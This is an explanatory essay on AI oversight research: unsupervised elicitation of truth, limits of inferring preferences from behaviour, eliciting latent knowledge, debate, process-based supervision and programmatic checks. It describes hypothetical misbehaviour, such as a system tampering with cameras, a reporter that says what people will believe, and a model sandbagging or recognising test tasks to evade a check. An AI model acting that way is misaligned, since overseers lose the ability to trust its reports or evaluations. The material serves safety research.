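The benchmarks so far are unusually easy for these methods because truth is the most prominent feature, about half of the claims are true, and every claim has a definite answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that each lack one of these properties.

The researchers tested prompting methods and probes, including CCS, on Llama 3.1 base models. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapping, which is similarly accurate but takes less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation by training a probe on labelled examples of an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and checking whether it carried over to a harder one.

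**Features that stand out more than truth.** In the first test, the model had to say which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. The prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually made a difference of less than 2. These results fit the idea that a feature's effect depends on how prominent it is to the model, and an expert's opinion is apparently very prominent.

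Canavan and colleagues then tested the methods on data without planted distractions. One dataset consists of political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about factual accuracy, the answers from nearly every method matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions were probes that combined many PCA directions. On a set of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception on this dataset, and the PCA combinations failed. Without labels, a user could not have known which method to trust on which dataset.

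**Unbalanced data.** Anyone looking for rare misconduct will have mostly innocent examples. This should be a problem for CCS because it subtracts averages. If every claim in the training data is correct, the "Yes" statements are all true, and subtracting their average removes whatever true statements have in common. By the same reasoning, training on only incorrect claims should be just as bad. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did become much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both methods did as well as with balanced data or better, which the theory doesn't explain.

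The results were worse on the more realistic task of telling harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method rates a random harmless sequence as safer than a random malicious one, where guessing would give 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on labelled number comparisons scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. In a post about the study, Canavan and colleagues add that scores were already low with balanced data, partly because features such as answer length stood out.

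**Questions without an answer.** The third dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give the correct solutions high scores, the incorrect ones low scores, and the opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores for GSM8K and Var(X) is the variance for an equal mixture of both kinds of claim. If a method treats opinions exactly like mathematics, the result is 50 percent. If the opinions have the same average score but spread only a third as widely, it is 90 percent. Every method without access to the true labels scored below 60 percent, including some that ranked the GSM8K solutions well. CCS had mostly learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping ended up marking all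 the politically liberal answers as correct.

The two hopes in the title are to combine many probes, in case one has found the truth, and to use easy labelled examples to choose among the distinctions an unsupervised method finds. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. The second also needs labels, although labels for easy questions are cheap and people can be confident in them.

### What people still supply

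None of these methods uses labels on individual training items. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes its fine-tuning as "without external supervision", which is mostly accurate with respect to labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, describes the supervision more carefully, calling the search for coherent labels unsupervised but the whole training pipeline semi-supervised.

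The wording of the task is the most important human contribution that remains. A sentence such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" specifies which of the model's concepts to apply, but unlike the rules of chess, it leaves the model to interpret the words. A post by the developers of ICM (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*) says that the algorithm "does not obviate the need for human input", such as a task description or a written constitution. The later paper adds that people must check whether the model interprets a constitution as they intended.

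People also set the rule for which labels contradict each other. This is easy for comparisons, because A can't be both better and worse than B. For TruthfulQA, the rule indirectly brought in information from the answer key. The rule matters, because when Wen and colleagues removed it on Alpaca, ICM almost always ended up giving every item the same label.

A base model learns concepts such as helpfulness only from how people use the words in their writing. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have even used ICM to label moral judgements, where people disagree about the right labels.

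Test labels also affect more than the final score. Burns and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues both used them to decide which end of an unsupervised probe means "true". Canavan and colleagues also took activations from the network layer where CCS worked best on the original GSM8K data, and finding that layer requires knowing the answers. Wen and colleagues gave CCS the same advantages when they compared it with ICM. Choosing between two ends takes very little information, and in these studies it mostly makes the probes look better than they would without labels.

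### Truth or common belief?

Wen and colleagues' claim to match human supervision holds up for small training sets on GSM8K, and roughly for the blog posts. It's doubtful for TruthfulQA because of the leaked labels. On Alpaca, where ICM beat human supervision, the standard was the majority preference of four people. A method that finds common opinion would do well on that test, since a model trained on the writing of millions of people may predict a majority better than any one annotator can.

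The blog posts are the best evidence that the method can go further than human annotators. The correct answers were facts about the writers, and the model found patterns that the annotators missed. But there was no popular but false theory about those posts that the method could have followed instead. The professor's answers and the political statements are closer to a case where such a theory exists, and there the methods often followed the professor or the politics.

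Before 1980, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A model trained only on medical writing from that time would probably label "reducing stress helps to prevent ulcers" as true and "antibiotics can cure most ulcers" as false. These labels make each other more predictable, don't contradict each other, and agree with the model's training data on ulcers, so ICM would give them a high score. The correct labels would score lower because they would look like exceptions to the pattern in that data.

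A capable model might still represent the truth in such a case, if it had learned from evidence that people overlooked. It would then contain two coherent sets of labels, one for its own conclusions and one for what people believe. In a comment under the developers' post, a researcher who was supervising follow-up work on ICM said the test that matters is whether the method still works when an AI knows what people want to hear and believes something else. None of the experiments here includes a model known to be in that state.

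Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind could go unnoticed, because unsupervised elicitation is most useful where nobody has labels to check it. Doctors found the error about ulcers only by going outside the literature, through biopsies that showed bacteria in the stomach and trials in which antibiotics cured patients.

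## Can a system's goals be checked without asking people?

Biopsies and drug trials could settle what causes ulcers because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But if a drug cures most ulcers and causes a week of nausea, whether a particular patient should take it depends partly on how much that patient minds nausea. A system that recommends the drug therefore needs some evidence about the patient's preferences, however much it knows about medicine.

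Evidence of what people want can come from sources other than labels. The patient may have turned down a similar drug last year, or complained about one in an email. But the evidence has to come from people somehow, because the question is partly about their wishes. The rest of the question is about what the system will do and what will happen as a result. Software can check some of that without asking anyone, once somebody has decided what to look for.

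### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn what people want without asking them, by looking for a reward that would explain their behaviour. The method normally assumes that people pursue their goals well, at least on average. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption.

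Suppose that Sam always orders tea at a café that serves only tea and coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Orders tea whatever it is worth to her |

An assistant will bring Sam tea if it accepts the first explanation and coffee if it accepts the second. Watching her for longer doesn't show which is right. If she also always takes the window seat, the second explanation still fits if we assume she dislikes window seats.

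The general argument has five steps.

1. A person's behaviour π results from a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. In symbols, p(R) = π. All of the person's biases and mistakes belong to the planner.
2. An observer can learn π at most. Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.
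3. Every possible reward function is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
4. Preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when many theories fit the same data, doesn't reliably pick out the right pair.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and these can't come from observation alone.

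The fourth step is the surprising one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The opposite pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and takes only two extra minus signs to write down, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's preferences from their reverse.

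Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the simplest pairs are useless, such as the indifferent explanation, which needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic pair would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

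This part of the argument is weaker, and the paper states it only as a conjecture. A realistic account of a person is surely complex, but so is the person's behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might contain such an account. The useless pairs would then be no simpler than the intended one. This objection does not affect the argument from opposites. The intended pair might be shorter than its opposite by two minus signs, but a difference that small can depend on the choice of programming language.

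Examining a person's internal reasoning might help identify her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think his are better. If we could read her mental procedure, we might see whether she judged the odds from her cards or from his confident manner. But we would first have to know what each part of the procedure represents.

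### Would modest assumptions be enough?

The natural reply is that people aren't anti-rational. If we assume Sam picks the better drink more often than the worse one, we can rule out the second explanation in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of reply and hope a few minimal assumptions will be enough. But it is hard to find assumptions that are strong enough to be useful and still true.

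A common assumption is that people are rational apart from random mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example where this fails. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long work will take, but a learner that allows only for random mistakes can't infer whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later.

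Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around small grids where some squares carried rewards. A neural network was given 8,000 demonstrations and had to infer both the rewards and how the simulated people planned. The researchers then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

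| Assumption about the simulated people | Share of possible reward (percent) |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0 |
| Rational with random slips | 79.7 |
| Nearly rational at first, then adjusted to fit the data | 86.4 |
| None about rationality | 2.6 |

The last version was nearly useless for finding rewards, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the walls of the grid moved, it predicted 72.4 percent of the perfectly rational agent's moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from near-rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem, in which a system can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want.

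The experiment supports the modest reply, at least for simple simulated agents. The researchers could score the result only because they had chosen the true rewards themselves, and nobody knows the true rewards for real people.

Another approach is to state how far from optimal each person might be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a declared amount ε. In the café, let tea be worth x to Sam and coffee 1 − x. By ordering tea, she loses nothing if x is at least 0.5, and 1 − 2x otherwise. The condition is

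$$\max(0,\,1-2x)\le\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.2, tea must be worth at least 0.4. If ε is 1, no value of x is ruled out.

Kim and colleagues prove that enough suitably varied demonstrators can narrow the possible rewards to those for which the ideal behaviour is optimal or nearly so, even if none of the demonstrators is close to ideal. But the declared bounds must be correct. If Sam orders tea out of habit although it is worth only 0.2 to her, she loses 0.6, and a declared bound of 0.2 rules out her true reward. Someone has to supply the bound, and no one can tell from Sam's orders whether it is correct.

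*Human irrationality* (2021) shows that an irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the observer models the irrationality correctly.

### Moral judgements without labels

People also write about what they value, and base models learn from that writing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used ICM, which searches for labels that predict one another, to draw out moral judgements. In a typical item, the model must label the claim "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false.

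On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81 percent accurate for all four base models tested, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. ICM did about as well as training on human labels, or better. Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied with the kind of question. The smallest Llama model improved from 65 to 86 percent on common-sense morality, but only from 52 to 60 percent on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant.

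In these tests, "accurate" means that the model agreed with people. Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements and is presented as a record of the participants' views, with no claim that those views are right. The ETHICS scenarios came largely from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The dataset includes only scenarios on which enough annotators agreed, such as four out of five, and excludes ambiguous ones.

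The scores are therefore good evidence that base models can reproduce widely shared moral opinions when ICM prompts them to. They provide little evidence about contested questions, which the ETHICS filter was designed to remove. And if the annotators shared a moral mistake, a model that made the same mistake would score higher than one that didn't. It is also much less clear what evidence could expose such a mistake than it was with ulcers.

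A third test combined statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as refugees or tall people. Base models gave the wrong answer on 12.0 percent of the statements, chat models on 9.9 percent and ICM on 4.1 percent. Here, too, someone had to decide which answers were wrong. The benchmark lists some statements as reversed, including one that people of a given group "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". A model apparently has to reject this statement about refugees to avoid an error, even though it is sometimes factually true.

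Alizadeh and colleagues say that people remain essential for checking the results and for judging moral questions in context.

### When people can't see what happened

Even a system that knew exactly what people want could be hard to check, because people may be unable to tell whether they are getting it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, but the footage won't show it.

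One remedy would be to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People would label its answers in cases where they know what happened. Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond and the question is whether it is still there. The reporter could be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe.

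| What happened | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | A viewer's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond in plain view | Diamond gone | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond in place | No | Yes | Yes |

On the first two rows, the labels are correct and both reporters match them, so training doesn't favor either one. Including the third row makes things worse because its label is wrong, so training penalizes the truthful reporter. Someone could correct that label by inspecting the vault in person. But another reporter could predict what the inspector would believe, and it would differ from the truthful one only where the tampering would fool the inspector too.

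This goes further than the two-worlds argument about unlabelled answers, because here people have correctly labelled every case except those they can't judge.

Training favours some solutions over others, such as simpler ones, so Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* probably goes too far in concluding that the AI has no reason to prefer the truth and might as well flip a coin. But nobody knows which reporter training would favour. A person's beliefs about a vault may be easier to compute than a translation of everything the predictor represents. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

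Researchers have suggested ways to favour the translator over the simulator. One is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since the simulator can ignore much of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the footage, then describe that situation. Its answers would depend on the internal state without translating any of it.

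These are worst-case arguments, and they don't show that ordinary training produces a human simulator. The previous section described methods that followed a professor's wrong answer, which is mild evidence that it could.

### Helping people to judge

Some safety proposals try to extend the range of cases people can judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate. Two AI systems give competing answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the more truthful and useful information, and the winner earns the reward. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

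"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which a person asks two AI systems where to go on holiday and then judges their debate. One recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed the dispute to a fact that the judge can check, but whether Bali is worth the express fee still depends on what the judge wants.

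In theory, debate lets a judge who can check only short arguments reach the right verdict on much harder questions, provided both sides argue perfectly. The debaters reduce a long argument to the single step they disagree about, which the judge must still assess correctly.

In the proposal's experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 percent to 88.9 percent when two debaters chose the pixels. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and model judges 76 percent, compared with 48 percent. Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, used only model judges. They did better with debate than by answering directly on similar reading tasks, but the results were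 mixed when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

All three experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. The results therefore support debate as a way of finding facts, but they do not show how well it works for questions about what people should want. A model can replace the human judge, but it still applies standards from its training.

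In process-based oversight, people judge how a system works instead of what it achieves. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* proposes breaking long tasks into steps that people can understand, and training AI on human demonstrations and feedback for each step. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might list the relevant studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those with too high a risk of bias, and summarise the rest.

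Ought, a research organisation, gives two reasons to train a system on reviewers' approval of each step instead of on outcomes. First, some outcomes come too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over decades. Second, a system that learns from outcomes has an incentive to make the measurements look good. For example, a system trained to guard a diamond might tamper with the camera if that is easier than protecting the diamond. If reviewers approve each step before it is carried out, and training uses only their approval, the system is never rewarded for successful tampering.

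Requiring reviewers to approve each step in advance limits the system to steps they can recognise as useful. Suppose an AI has spent months developing a drug and proposes to measure one compound again at a lower temperature. Its reason may draw on thousands of earlier results. To a reviewer, the proposal looks much like a hundred other possible measurements, and confirming that it is the best one could mean redoing much of the project. Reviewers working quickly would favour steps that sound sensible, and the AI could learn to write persuasive explanations for such steps.

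If this objection is right, process-based systems would fall behind just where AI understands something that people don't. AlphaZero didn't have this limitation because it was rewarded for winning at chess, whether or not a person would have approved of its moves. Ought concedes that training on final results can almost always do better on any single measure. The spread of RLVR since then suggests that developers are reluctant to give up this advantage. The safety benefit of process-based systems may still justify their weaker performance for decisions where a mistake would be very serious and reviewers have time to study each step.

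People use their judgement at nearly every point in a process-based system. They decide what the steps are, show how to do them and grade the attempts. In the iron example, someone also has to decide how much risk of bias is acceptable.

### Turning a question about behaviour into a test

Some questions about a system's goals can be answered without a person judging each output. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train a model that answers questions about another model's behaviour. It would turn each question into a Python program that anyone could run to check the answer.

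One question is whether a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on tests. Steinhardt's example program works as follows.

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. The model under examination does each task twice, once as written and once under a heading that announces a safety evaluation.
3. A third model, Qwen3-32B, rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
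4. The program reports whether the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the heading.

If the averages are 7.8 without the heading and 6.1 with it, the gap is 1.7 and the program returns "true". With a threshold of 2, it would return "false" for the same replies.

Transluce would run many such programs and train its oversight model to predict some of their outputs from others. For example, the model might have to find a kind of task where the gap exceeds 1.5. Steinhardt argues that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program gives the true output.

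That is right about the output, but the output may not answer the original question. The heading might make a model more cautious, and the judge might mistake caution for lack of skill. A model that recognised all 20 tasks as test questions might do equally badly with and without the heading, so there would be no gap between the two results. Someone has to decide whether the test measures what people intended, just as someone has to decide whether a theorem written in Lean means what people intended.

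Searching for large gaps also turns up flukes. If the difference between a model's two scores on a single task has a standard deviation of 4 points, chance alone will produce an average gap above 1.5 points for about one kind of task in twenty. Rerunning the program on new tasks would expose most of these flukes, and the plan has people run the code and examine the data.

Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that programs of this kind can express any well-defined oversight question. Much of the human judgement goes into making a question well defined. The table shows how this might be done for four of the plan's questions. The first check is Steinhardt's, and the others are simple illustrations.

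| Question | Possible check | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model sandbag? | Compare scores with and without a test heading | Who rates the replies, and how large a drop matters |
| Does it treat users differently once it infers who they are? | Change the clues about the user and compare the replies | Which differences are unfair |
| Does its written reasoning affect its answer? | Alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes | Which alterations ought to change the answer |
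| Does it have an objective it wouldn't admit to? | Look for choices that its stated goals don't explain | What counts as an objective, and what counts as a mistake |

A program could establish that a model gives simpler answers when it infers that the user is a child. Most people would approve of that, but would object if the model did the same for women.

The last question is the hardest to turn into a test because it raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem for a model instead of a person. A strange choice by the model might come from a hidden objective or from poor planning towards the stated one. Transluce's programs could also read and change the model's internal activations, which no one can do with Sam. As with the poker player, the result would depend on knowing what those activations represent.
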